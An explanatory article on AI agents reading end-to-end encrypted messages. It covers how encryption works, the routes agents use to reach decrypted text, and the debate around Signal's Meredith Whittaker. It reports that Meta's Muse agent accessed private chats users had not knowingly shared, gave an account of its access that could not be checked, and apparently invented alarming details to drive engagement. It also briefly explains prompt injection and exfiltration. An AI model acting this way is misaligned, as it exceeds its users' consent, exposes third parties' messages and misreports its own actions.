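# Do AI agents with access to encrypted messages undermine end-to-end security?

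## What does end-to-end encryption promise, and what is an AI agent?

With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the sender's and recipients' devices can turn a message back into readable text. The company that carries the messages cannot read them, and neither can a hacker who breaks into its servers or a government that orders it to hand over what it has. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage use E2EE by default. WhatsApp alone has about three billion users, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* (2026).

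An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads data and takes actions for a user through software tools. Phone makers and messaging companies now build agents into their products. These agents can summarise a group chat, draft a reply or look for a free evening, but they need the messages in readable form to do so. Cryptographers disagree about how much protection end-to-end encryption still provides once an agent has those messages.

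### One message from Alice to Bob

When Alice sends Bob a message, it goes from her phone to the messaging company's server and then to Bob, although on screen it seems to go straight to him (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025, *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*). Without further protection, the company could read everything. With E2EE, the message takes the same route but is encrypted so that the company can't read it.

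When Bob installs the app, his phone generates pairs of keys, which are very long numbers. Each pair has a public key, which anyone may have, and a private key, which stays secret on the phone. The phone uploads the public keys to the server so that other people's phones can find them. WhatsApp (2016) stated in the first white paper on its design that the server never has access to private keys.

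Alice's phone fetches Bob's public keys and combines them with its own private keys. Bob's phone combines Alice's public keys with its own private keys, and both calculations give the same number, a shared secret that never crosses the network. An eavesdropper who had copied all the public keys would still have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in any realistic time. However, the server hands out the public keys, so a dishonest server could give Alice a false one and intercept the conversation. Apps therefore let users compare a security code, which would differ between the two phones if someone had swapped the keys.

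The phones use the shared secret to derive a separate key for each message. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes the procedure, which Signal and WhatsApp have long used. Suppose Alice types, "Thursday works, I'm at the clinic until five. Somewhere quiet, and no nuts please." Her phone derives the next key in its chain and uses it to encrypt this readable text, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. The server stores the ciphertext until Bob's phone is online, then delivers it. Bob's phone derives the same key from its matching chain, checks that nobody altered the message on the way, and decrypts it.

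Both phones can then delete the key. The steps cannot be reversed, so a thief who copies today's keys cannot work out yesterday's. The phones also mix new secrets into the chain as the two people reply to each other, which locks the thief out of later messages too if he no longer has access to the phone.

Bob's app still keeps the decrypted text after the key is deleted, so that he can scroll back through his messages. The ratchet protects ciphertext that someone recorded on the network, but it doesn't protect this stored history. Software that can open Bob's chat can read last year's messages as easily as today's.

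The two phones are the endpoints of the conversation, the devices on which participants write or read messages. If Bob also reads his chats on a laptop, the laptop is an endpoint too. Under the definition in Knodel (2023), *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, an expired draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, an "end" can be a person, a device beside that person or a set of devices under the person's control. Every other system on the route only helps deliver the messages. Alice and Bob each have a full readable copy of the conversation on a device the other does not control.

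### The confidentiality guarantee

The draft requires any E2EE service to provide integrity, authentication, forward secrecy and confidentiality. Integrity means that the recipient can detect tampering, and authentication means that the two people can verify each other's identity. Forward secrecy protects old intercepted messages if keys are later stolen. Confidentiality is the property that AI agents put in question.

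Its exact meaning is stricter than "nobody else can read the message". In the formal definition that Knodel and colleagues give, an outsider with realistic computing power who knows the length of a message can guess no function of its content noticeably better than by chance. A function is anything that one could work out from the text: its first letter, whether the word "clinic" occurs in it, what language it is in, a one-line summary. Write *m* for the message, *ℓ* for its length, *c* for the ciphertext and *f* for any such function. For every feasible attacker *A* who has the ciphertext, there is a guesser *A′* who has only the length and does practically as well:

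$$\Pr[A(c,\ell)=f(m)] \le \Pr[A'(\ell)=f(m)] + \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is too small to make a practical difference, and "chance" includes whatever an outsider could guess without the ciphertext. Someone who knows that Alice and Bob eat together every Thursday will guess that a Wednesday message is about dinner, and will often be right. Encryption guarantees that having the ciphertext does not improve that guess.

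Suppose half of Alice's messages mention the clinic. An outsider who guesses by tossing a coin will be right half the time. If a system let that outsider guess correctly 60 percent of the time, it would fail the definition, even if nobody outside the conversation had read a word. By the same standard, a topic label or a summary is a leak if it reaches anyone other than the sender and the recipients. The dispute is over whether an agent that reads on Bob's behalf is such an outsider. Length is the one exception, since an observer can often tell a one-word answer from a long explanation by the size of the ciphertext.

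All this holds only if the mathematical problem behind the encryption is as hard as cryptographers think, the app's code is correct, the device is free of intruders, and the users take reasonable care. Most people trust the company to get the code right. WhatsApp does not publish its source code, though Green argues that if WhatsApp had a hidden channel that copied everyone's messages to its owner, Meta, experts who take the app apart would almost certainly find it.

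In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", in a statement reproduced in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat. Better algorithms already exist, and *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises users above all to keep their software up to date. Signal added a third ratchet to protect against quantum computers in October 2025 (*Signal Protocol · Post-Quantum Cryptography*). An agent on Bob's phone doesn't need a weakness in the encryption, because it works on text the phone has already decrypted.

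### What the guarantee has never covered

End-to-end encryption protects messages as they travel between endpoints. A thief or police officer holding Bob's unlocked phone can still read his messages. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) lists this among the standard limits of end-to-end encryption. Malware on the phone can also let an attacker read the messages remotely. A routine phone backup may copy the whole message history to Apple or Google, and whether those companies can read it depends on settings that many users have never opened.

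Bob himself can also share Alice's words by copying them into another app or taking a screenshot. Encryption can't prevent this, because any method that lets him read a message also lets him show it to someone. Knodel and colleagues compare this with a letter, which Alice's friend can pass around once it is open, however carefully she sealed it. They also point out that a friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set up a phone or an app to send out readable copies automatically, which an ordinary user would find very hard to notice.

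Metadata, the information around a message, also falls outside the guarantee. It includes who wrote to whom, when, how often, from which network address and in which groups. Servers need some of it to deliver messages. According to the 2023 draft, metadata is often as sensitive as the content. For example, a log of several messages a day between Alice and a clinic would reveal a good deal even if every word were encrypted.

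### What an AI agent is

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) describes AI agents as software applications that use large language models to interact with people or other agents. A large language model is a statistical program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, a word or part of a word at a time. Its developers first train it on vast amounts of text, which sets the billions of numbers that determine its output. Answering a request, which engineers call inference, normally does not change those numbers. So a model does not permanently learn Alice's message by summarising it, although the company may keep the request and use it for training later.

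The model works only on the text in its context window. That text includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents or messages that the surrounding program has added. An agent "reads" a chat when a program copies the chat's plaintext into the window.

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding program can run for it, such as searching the web, opening a calendar or sending a message. The agent works in a loop. The model produces a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that remains after the session ends and can be loaded into later context windows. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026),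 a survey of hardware protections for agents, similarly divides the places that need protecting into planning, memory, action and coordination with other agents.

This design creates two dangers. The first is prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. This can happen because Bob's request and a stranger's message enter the same context window as the same kind of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. The second is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. An agent that can both read a chat and send information out is able to do this.

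Where the model runs matters a great deal. On-device processing keeps the text on Bob's phone, but a phone has room only for smaller models. In early 2025 the main model on Apple's phones had about three billion parameters (the numbers set in training), while the largest commercial models had hundreds of times as many. Cloud processing sends the text to a company's servers. The connection is encrypted, but the server normally has to decrypt the text before a model can use it. Some companies run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected part of a processor meant to hide data from the machine's operator. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system for summarising messages.

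An assistant's access to conversations matters just as much. A standalone chatbot inside a messaging app receives only what the user types to it. Meta AI in WhatsApp came close to this in March 2025. People could write to it in a separate chat or mention it in a group, where it received only the messages that mentioned it or replied to it. An integrated assistant processes the conversation itself. An operating-system agent, which is built into the system software, has the widest access, including access that ordinary apps lack. Klosowski (2026) reports in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that over the past year both Google and Apple have released AI features of this sort that can read the contents of apps, in part by analysing the screen.

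### Bob asks for help with dinner

Bob has Alice's message about Thursday on his phone. He tells his agent, "Book dinner for Alice and me. It's all in our chat." The program puts this request into the context window, and the model produces a call for the recent messages. The agent may get them directly from the messaging app, or it may take a screenshot and extract the text, which SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) describes as a common method. Once the chat is in the window, the model searches for quiet restaurants that can cook without nuts. It picks one from the results and fills in the booking form for half past six, adding "guest with nut allergy" in the remarks field. It then puts the dinner in Bob's calendar and sends him a confirmation.

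Alice never wrote the word "allergy". The model inferred it from what she did write, and since the formal guarantee covers every function of a message, the remark on the booking form counts as her content just as a quotation would. Her words, or things derived from them, may now exist as plaintext in all of these places:

| Place | What is there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's phone | The message as she typed it | Alice |
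| Bob's messaging app | The decrypted message, on the screen and in the chat history | Bob |
| The agent's working copy on Bob's phone | A screenshot or the extracted text of the chat | Bob and the maker of the agent |
| The context window | The recent chat, Bob's request and the results of each tool | Bob, if the model runs on his phone; otherwise the company whose server runs it |
| Chat logs, if the AI company keeps them | The request, the messages sent with it and the answers | The AI company |
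| The agent's memory | A note such as "Alice can't eat nuts" | Bob or the AI company |
| The search service | A query about quiet restaurants and nuts | The search company |
| The restaurant's booking system | The time, the names and the remark about an allergy | The restaurant and its booking provider |
| Bob's calendar | "Dinner with Alice, after her clinic appointment" | Bob and the calendar provider |
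| Backups of either phone | Copies of the chat history, unless the owner has turned on encrypted backup | Apple, Google or another storage company |

The table leaves out the messaging company's server because the server still holds only ciphertext. Alice knew about the first two places, and perhaps the backups, when she pressed send. She can't learn about the others from the encryption protocol.

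## How do AI agents get to read encrypted messages?

Bob's agent could book the dinner only because something on his phone gave it the text of the chat. This can happen in several ways, and nearly all of them need only Bob's permission, so nobody asks Alice. The agent may see anything from the first line of a new message to years of history, and the text may stay on the device or go straight to a company's servers.

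### Features inside the messaging app

A messaging company can put an AI feature in its own app. The app already has the decrypted chat, so the feature needs no permission from the operating system, and the company decides which messages the model receives. WhatsApp's message summaries work this way. They are off by default. If Bob turns them on and asks for a summary, his phone sends the unread messages in that chat, including Alice's, to Meta's servers, where the model runs inside a trusted execution environment. WhatsApp doesn't tell Alice that he asked for a summary.

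A group message that mentions Meta AI also reaches Meta in readable form, because the company's assistant is then one of the recipients.

### Screen reading by the operating system

To show a message on the screen, a messaging app must pass the decrypted text to the phone's operating system. The operating system can therefore always access whatever is on the screen, as Activist Checklist points out in *Is Apple Intelligence reading my Signal messages?* This mattered little for years because operating systems did not use the text, but Apple and Google have now given their assistants features that can use it.

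Google calls its screen-reading feature Intelligent Screen Context, and Apple calls its own Onscreen Awareness or Visual Intelligence, according to Klosowski. Apple's is part of Siri AI, the new Siri that came with iOS 27. Google's lets Gemini read the screen automatically, but at the end of November 2026 it did so only in English, and Siri AI did not yet support Chinese, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Once a user turns the assistant on, it can see whatever part of a conversation is on the display, including messages from people who have turned the same feature off on their own phones.

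It is harder to say where the text goes next. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, wrote on 20 November that these agents scan the screen to "answer your questions and do your bidding", in a post quoted in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026). Whittaker says the captured text ends up in whatever local database or remote server the agent is using, where Signal can no longer control it. This is a warning about where the text can go, not a measurement of what Siri AI or Gemini sends. Apple's system handles some requests on the phone and passes harder ones to Apple's servers, and Activist Checklist complains that users can't tell which requests go where. Apple offers a log of the requests that left the phone, but users can check it only afterwards.

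Signal now blocks this kind of capture by default on iPhones and Android phones. It has no such block on the Mac, where users have to exclude Signal in Siri's settings.

### Google's change to Gemini and WhatsApp

An assistant can also work through a messaging app instead of looking at the screen. In June 2025 Google emailed Android users that from 7 July Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". That setting lets Google keep people's conversations with Gemini and use them to improve its models. Until then, people who wanted to use Gemini with WhatsApp had to leave it on.

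Many people took the email to mean that Gemini would start reading their chats. Google answered that the change was good for privacy, because users could now send a message or start a call by voice without letting the company keep the history. According to its help page, Gemini could not read or summarise WhatsApp messages, but Google Assistant or the Utilities feature might be able to view messages, and to read and answer WhatsApp notifications, on Gemini's behalf.

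Under the change announced in the email, the connection was on unless the user had already switched it off, so users who didn't want it had to act. Those who had turned off Gemini's history, believing this kept Gemini out of other apps, now had to find a second setting. Some alarmed coverage suggested that Google would collect everyone's WhatsApp history, but the email did not announce that.

### Continuous capture

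Siri AI and Gemini use what is on the screen to help with what the user is doing. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 computers, records the screen so that the user can search it later. While it is on, Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds if something has changed, recognises the text in each picture, and builds a searchable index (for queries such as "the restaurant Alice mentioned in March"). The pictures and the index stay on the computer.

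Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers soon showed that other software on the computer could easily read the text Recall stored. Microsoft withdrew the feature, encrypted the stored data, required users to confirm their identity before opening it, and made Recall optional. It released the new version in April 2025. Signal responded the next month by turning on a setting that keeps its Windows 11 app out of screenshots.

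Recall takes no actions, so it isn't an agent by the definition used here, but an agent could search the kind of index it builds. Recall also defeats disappearing messages, a protection many people rely on. If Alice sets her messages to disappear after an hour, Bob's app deletes them on time, but any picture Recall took in the meantime remains.

### Notifications

After Bob's phone decrypts a new message from Alice, Signal gives the operating system a readable preview to display on the lock screen. The notification system then has a copy of Alice's words outside Signal's own storage.

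On Android, a user can give another app access to notifications, for example so that a smartwatch can show incoming messages. The permission covers notifications from other apps in general, so Bob does not have to approve Signal by name. An agent with this permission receives the sender's name and as much of the message as the preview shows. It doesn't see older messages or Bob's replies, but over a few months it could collect most of what Alice sends him.

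iPhones are stricter with other companies' apps, although Apple's own AI can summarise notifications. Activist Checklist rates the rumour that Apple Intelligence was "scanning your Signal messages" as only partly accurate: it summarised the text in Signal's notifications and did not open the messages stored in the app. Turning off the previews stops it.

A US criminal case showed how long these previews can last. The defendant had set Signal messages to disappear and had deleted the app, but the FBI recovered message text from the iPhone's notification database, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4.2 Patches Flaw That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* (2026). The phone had kept the text because its owner let Signal show message content on the lock screen. Apple fixed the flaw in April 2026. No AI agent was involved, but any software that can read notifications gets message text from the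 same copies.

### Accessibility tools

Android and macOS let users give an app very broad powers over other apps because some people with disabilities depend on them. A blind person's screen reader needs the text of every button and message on the display, and people who can't use a mouse or touchscreen need software that can press buttons for them. An AI agent needs the same powers to operate a computer the way a person does.

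An agent with accessibility access can read the text in a Signal window. If it can also scroll and open chats, it can read older messages, so this route potentially exposes far more than notifications do. Whittaker has called such tools a "skeleton key" for AI agents and described the launch of agents with this much access as "technologically reckless" (Uniting Now, 2026, *META'S NEW AI ASSISTANT UNEXPECTEDLY ACCESSED PRIVATE SIGNAL CHATS*). Operating-system makers can't just remove accessibility access, because disabled people depend on it. They need a way to distinguish a screen reader from an agent when both request the same access.

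### Files on disk

Messaging apps store their message history in files. On iPhones and iPads, each app runs in a sandbox, a closed area that other apps cannot look into, but a Mac user can give an app access to the full disk, as Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) explains. Android separates each app's private files much as the iPhone does. Ordinary Windows programs can open most files belonging to the person who runs them.

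Many agents for the Mac need more access than a sandbox allows. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer John Gruber, who observed that the Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude apps for the Mac are all missing from Apple's App Store, which requires sandboxing. He said they "do too many things outside" the sandbox.

An agent with full disk access can read messages without a notification or an open window, including messages that were on the computer before the agent was installed. Some messaging apps, such as Signal, encrypt their own files, but the computer must also hold the keys to decrypt them, or Bob could not read his messages there. Whittaker concedes that Signal's new screenshot block is "incomplete" for this reason. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) reports that the block does not stop agents from using the file system to reach content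 already on the device.

### Connectors and linked devices

A connector is software that links the agent to an outside service such as email or a calendar, usually after Bob signs in and approves the connection. The data then travels from that service to wherever the agent runs, so the agent doesn't have to look at Bob's phone.

For example, each user of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, gets a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent runs on this machine and stores the data and credentials for connected services there. Some data leaves the machine for the model to process, and some leaves as technical reports on how the system is running. Meta built the first connectors to these services with the companies that run them. Muse can also write its own connector for any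 service that lets other programs connect to it.

End-to-end encrypted messengers rarely offer outside companies a connector to private chats, since their servers hold no readable messages. But they let users link a second device. When Bob links his laptop to WhatsApp by scanning a code, the laptop gets its own keys, and Alice's phone then encrypts a copy of each message she sends Bob for the laptop too. Software that imitates a laptop can be linked the same way. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can use WhatsApp like this, and Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Paul, who covered the launch for Reuters.

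An agent linked in this way is an endpoint in the cryptographic sense, because Alice's phone encrypts messages to keys that the agent's computer holds. The agent receives whole messages as they arrive, and often part of the earlier history. If it runs on a rented server, the plaintext is on that server. Bob approves all this by scanning one code, and Alice sees the same chat with Bob as before.

### Muse and Apple's Messages app

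Muse came to the Mac on 18 September, ten days after its launch. It could work with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail in Apple's own apps, according to a TechCrunch report that Tsai quotes. Later that month Jason Aten, a contributing editor at *Inc. Magazine*, posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Messages, the app that carries iMessage. Aten said he had never given Muse access to his messages.

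When a user asked Meta's Muse AI where it had got its information, it replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history," and added that it had not been reading his texts. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) made the much more serious charge that Muse was taking messages "past and present" and uploading them to Meta's cloud, even if the user had explicitly told it not to.

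These accounts describe different routes. Previews would have given Muse only new messages, while past messages would have required access to the files or the app itself. Muse's own answer doesn't establish which route it used, because a language model produces a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it has a record of what the surrounding program did. A log of the program's actions would be much better evidence. The screenshots support only the conclusion that Muse obtained information about a private conversation in a way its user did not understand.

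Apple responded within days, announcing at the start of October that it would make it more obvious when an AI agent requests access to all the data on a Mac, Reuters reported. In mid-November, it changed macOS to give people more control over what agents can use.

### The Reuters investigation

By then Meta's staff had noticed similar behavior. For *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds the agent. By the time Reuters published the investigation on 18 November, people had downloaded Muse more than ten million times.

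One employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote, adding that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not remember being asked for it. A colleague who had been surprised in the same way replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android.

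Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems:

- On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text through its permission to read notifications, as the employees had described.
- On an Apple laptop, it combined the accessibility tools with screenshots.
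- On an iPhone, the same requests failed, as Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, reports.

In both successful tests, Muse bypassed Meta's Connector tool, where people choose which apps to link. It used permissions that the user had to grant during set-up for Muse to work. A user who checked the list of connected apps would not have found Signal there.

The tests did not break Signal's encryption, and Paul does not suggest that they did. They also did not fully reproduce what happened to the employee, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages and she had asked for nothing. The tests therefore show that the route was open and that Muse would use it when asked, but not why Muse used it unasked in her case. The iPhone result applies only to the testers' set-up, and Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) warns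 against treating it as a guarantee for every device or later version. It also notes that an Apple update had already restricted the Mac route by the time the investigation appeared.

### Meta's reply on permissions

Daniel Roberts, a spokesperson for Meta, called the examples "isolated incidents". He told Reuters that Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta added that employees have versions of Muse that the public does not.

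That last point does little to rebut the Signal findings, since Reuters reproduced the access with people who don't work for Meta. The reply on permissions is stronger, at least for the Mac, where the steps Meta describes are hard to complete by accident. On Android, the employee's colleague described the access as a default, while Meta describes it as a choice. A set-up process that asks for notification access along with several other things could look like either one, depending on how closely the user reads.

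Even if every user pressed "allow", it is unclear what they agreed to. A person may let an agent see notifications so that it can remind them of a delivery, without thinking about their sister's messages on Signal, which she never agreed to share with the agent. Android's permission covers both, although Muse's list of connectors suggests that they are separate.

### The messages Meta called hallucinations

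Employees also complained in the internal posts that Muse had written to them about childcare requests and product orders that were not theirs, and had brought up career advice unprompted. One man was getting regular updates on fishing weather and tides when Muse added two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and was afraid it was sending him someone else's information. Muse also offered to contact someone selling a coffee table, and the employee who received the offer wrote that this was "not my conversation".

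Roberts said that many of these were hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) and that Meta had already dealt with them. Earlier in November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to make things up to do so. He wrote that these inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety".

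Paul could not establish whether Muse had shown people other users' real data or had made it up. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", which goes further than the investigation Ma was summarising. The precision of the figures doesn't settle the question, because a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. To find out, someone would have to check Meta's records for a matching account. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a joint investigation by several US states, which may try to answer the question. It concerns reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

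Whatever they find, the bank balances and the Signal reminder are separate problems. If the balances were real, Meta's cloud mixed up its customers' accounts, which could also happen at a service that never handles encrypted messages. If Muse made them up, nobody's data leaked. The Signal result holds either way because it is based on text that Muse retrieved in front of the testers. Meta defended that retrieval as something users had permitted and did not call it a hallucination.

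### Routes by platform

The table shows the routes as they were at the beginning of December 2026. It leaves out features inside a messaging app because these depend more on the app than on the device.

| Route | iPhone | Android | Mac | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen capture by the system | Siri AI, if the user turns it on; Signal blocks it by default | Gemini's screen context, in English only; Signal blocks it when it detects an assistant | Siri AI; the user must exclude Signal in the settings | Recall, on some computers, if the user turns it on; Signal blocks it by default |
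| Notifications | Apple's own summaries; Muse could not read Signal in the Reuters test | Any app with notification access; Muse read Signal this way | Muse told Aten that it had seen previews of Messages | Apps with notification access |
| Accessibility tools | Closed to other companies' apps | Apps with accessibility permission | Muse read Signal this way, together with screenshots; Apple has since restricted the route | Open to most programs, usually without a special permission |
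| Message files on disk | Sandbox keeps other apps out | Sandbox keeps other apps out | Apps with full disk access | Most programs the user runs, unless the messaging app encrypts its files |
| Connectors and linked devices | The user approves a link; the text goes to wherever the agent runs | Same as iPhone | Same as iPhone | Same as iPhone |

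## Is encryption broken if an agent reads a message after it is decrypted?

In the Reuters test, Muse retrieved Signal messages by reading text that Signal had already decrypted for the user. Signal's encryption worked as designed, but another company's assistant still obtained the messages. Some people conclude that the encryption is as strong as before and that the complaint is really about phones. Others, including Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, think a messaging app can no longer keep its promise to users once the operating system lets agents read their chats.

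### The argument that nothing is broken

Bob's agent could read every chat on his phone without making the encryption any easier for an outsider to break. Whittaker (2026) accepts this in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, describing Signal's protocol as formally verified and saying that years of expert scrutiny have shown it to be robust.

The next premise is that end-to-end encryption has always assumed the endpoint can be trusted. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green, the technical guarantee is that while a message is in transit, its plaintext is available only to the participants' devices and to anyone the participants or their devices choose to share it with. The guarantee does not cover what happens after delivery, so the encryption has not failed if a recipient has to hand over their phone in a lawsuit.

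The last premise is that Bob may show Alice's messages to other people, and that an agent is another reader he has picked. A lawyer's secretary may open the post, summarise it and draft replies, and few of the lawyer's correspondents would say that someone had intercepted their letters. Bob could also copy the chat into a chatbot himself. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* accepts that this would not strictly violate E2EE, though it might violate the norms of the conversation. Meta defends its own AI features with a similar idea. According to Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, Meta stresses that these features start only when users choose to engage with them, and that the assistant can't read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it.

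Knodel and colleagues answer the copy-and-paste comparison by arguing that Bob never promised Alice to keep her messages away from AI companies, but the company behind an encrypted messenger has promised not to access them and to design its systems accordingly. Pasting is also one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in feature makes the same disclosure routine for everyone who uses the app, and the company that advertises the encryption encourages it.

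The secretary comparison has a similar weakness. A secretary works for the lawyer, who gives the instructions and can see roughly what happens to the letters. But the company that makes Bob's agent writes many of the agent's instructions, may run it on the company's computers, and can change it with an update. The same company's agent may also be reading messages on Alice's phone and on millions of others. The comparison works best for an agent that Bob chose, that runs on his phone, and does only what he asks.

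### How Whittaker's argument developed

Whittaker made an early version of her argument in 2024, about Microsoft's Recall. In 404 Media's *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*, she called Recall a "plaintext honeypot" and said it violated the contract between Signal and the person using it. She objected that Microsoft, as the maker of the operating system, had subverted an agreement it was not part of.

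In early 2025 she extended this to agents. An agent that arranges an evening with friends needs access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying that this would take something like "root permission", the highest level of control over a device. She said the agent would probably read all that data unencrypted, because no model could do the work on encrypted data.

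That November she told Nolan that an agent's access to Signal messages "is an attack vector and that really nullifies our reason for being". The worry is that a spy agency that can't break Signal's encryption could attack the agent instead to steal the messages.

At Davos in January 2026 she described agents in the operating system as "breaking the blood-brain barrier", meaning the separation between the operating system and the apps that run on it. She argued that without this separation, no app can guarantee privacy on its own. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* supports her argument with the work of the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found hundreds of exposed control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent. One operator had left the credentials for linking a device to Signal in a panel that anyone could open, so a stranger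 could have added a device to the account and read the messages. This is good evidence that an agent can give attackers a way around encryption. It is weaker evidence about agents in operating systems, since Clawdbot is not part of one and the operator had set it up badly.

By June, Whittaker was using a stronger word, "backdoor." Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by listening to family group chats to learn what everyone wanted. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports her saying that this would require, among other things, access to the user's Signal messages and the ability to write to siblings on the user's behalf, and that it would amount to "a kind of a backdoor" in Signal. A backdoor usually means a way in that the participants don't know about or can't refuse.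 The person who asked Copilot to do the shopping would know about this one, but the siblings might not.

On 28 October she warned of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer", as quoted in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*. Her November post gave two reasons. Signal can't easily keep agents out without spoiling its own app, and Apple and Google document their agents so poorly that Signal's developers had spent months investigating what the software does. By this point, her main concern was that Apple and Google would decide how private a Signal chat is, even if nobody stole a message.

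Her claim about control is right, but messaging apps depended on the operating system before AI agents existed, since it could always read the screen. The Next Web goes further, concluding that an agent with access to plaintext makes encryption irrelevant to privacy. The agent gives attackers another target, but Signal's server still holds only ciphertext.

Whittaker also warns that people who turn off the new screenshot block may expose their contacts' messages and "break our privacy guarantees". Yet Bob could always take a screenshot of Alice's message and send it to anyone. So the guarantee she has in mind must cover more than secure delivery. It seems to be a promise that no company will routinely collect the conversation.

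Signal has an interest in this dispute, since its rivals are adding AI features that it does not offer. Whittaker told Nolan that "no one wants AI in their messaging app", but Nolan found that people have mixed views and some want translation and summaries. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is also concerned about agents. Klosowski, who writes for the group, calls Signal's block a useful barrier against a problem the group had campaigned on throughout the year.

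### What Knodel and colleagues count as end-to-end encrypted

Knodel and her colleagues at New York University and Cornell asked whether AI processing of encrypted messages can be compatible with E2EE. Much of their answer follows from their definition of a third party as anyone other than the sender and the intended recipient of a particular message. If Bob types a question to an assistant, the assistant is the intended recipient, so the company that runs it is not a third party to his question. But if the assistant fetches Alice's messages to answer him, the company is a third party to those messages.

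They also count anything derived from a message, such as a topic label, as content, in line with the formal definition of confidentiality. Removing the sensitive parts of a message first would not be enough, because what is sensitive depends on context and software can't reliably identify it. Encryption avoids this problem by protecting every part of every message.

The same reasoning applies to training. A model trained on private messages is a derivative of them, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word. Knodel and colleagues compare such a model to a bundle of private messages, because every user who asks it a question gets an answer that depends on those messages.

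They then sort apps into five categories, from "Strict E2EE" to "No E2EE". The examples show where they placed each app in March 2025.

| Category | What the app offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict E2EE | No third party sees or uses any content, whatever the settings | No major app |
| 2. E2EE in current practice | The same, except for small, common features that each user can turn off | Signal, WhatsApp |
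| 3. E2EE with opt-out | Full E2EE is available, but it is off by default or users can turn it off | Zoom |
| 4. E2EE options available | E2EE covers some features or chats, and no setting extends it to everything | Telegram |
| 5. No E2EE | The app may encrypt messages, but not from end to end | None named |

No major app is in the first category because even Signal has features such as link previews. To show a picture of a linked page, the app has to have a third party process the link. Knodel and colleagues tolerate this because it reveals little and users can turn it off. They are less tolerant of AI assistants, which may process a large share of a person's messages.

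An AI feature that keeps all content on the phone leaves an app in its category. Any other AI feature moves an app down from the top two categories, and how far depends on the off switch:

- The app falls to category 3 if the feature is off by default or if users can turn it off for the whole app.
- It falls to category 4 if the feature is on by default and users can turn it off only in particular chats.
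- It falls to category 5 if users can't turn it off.

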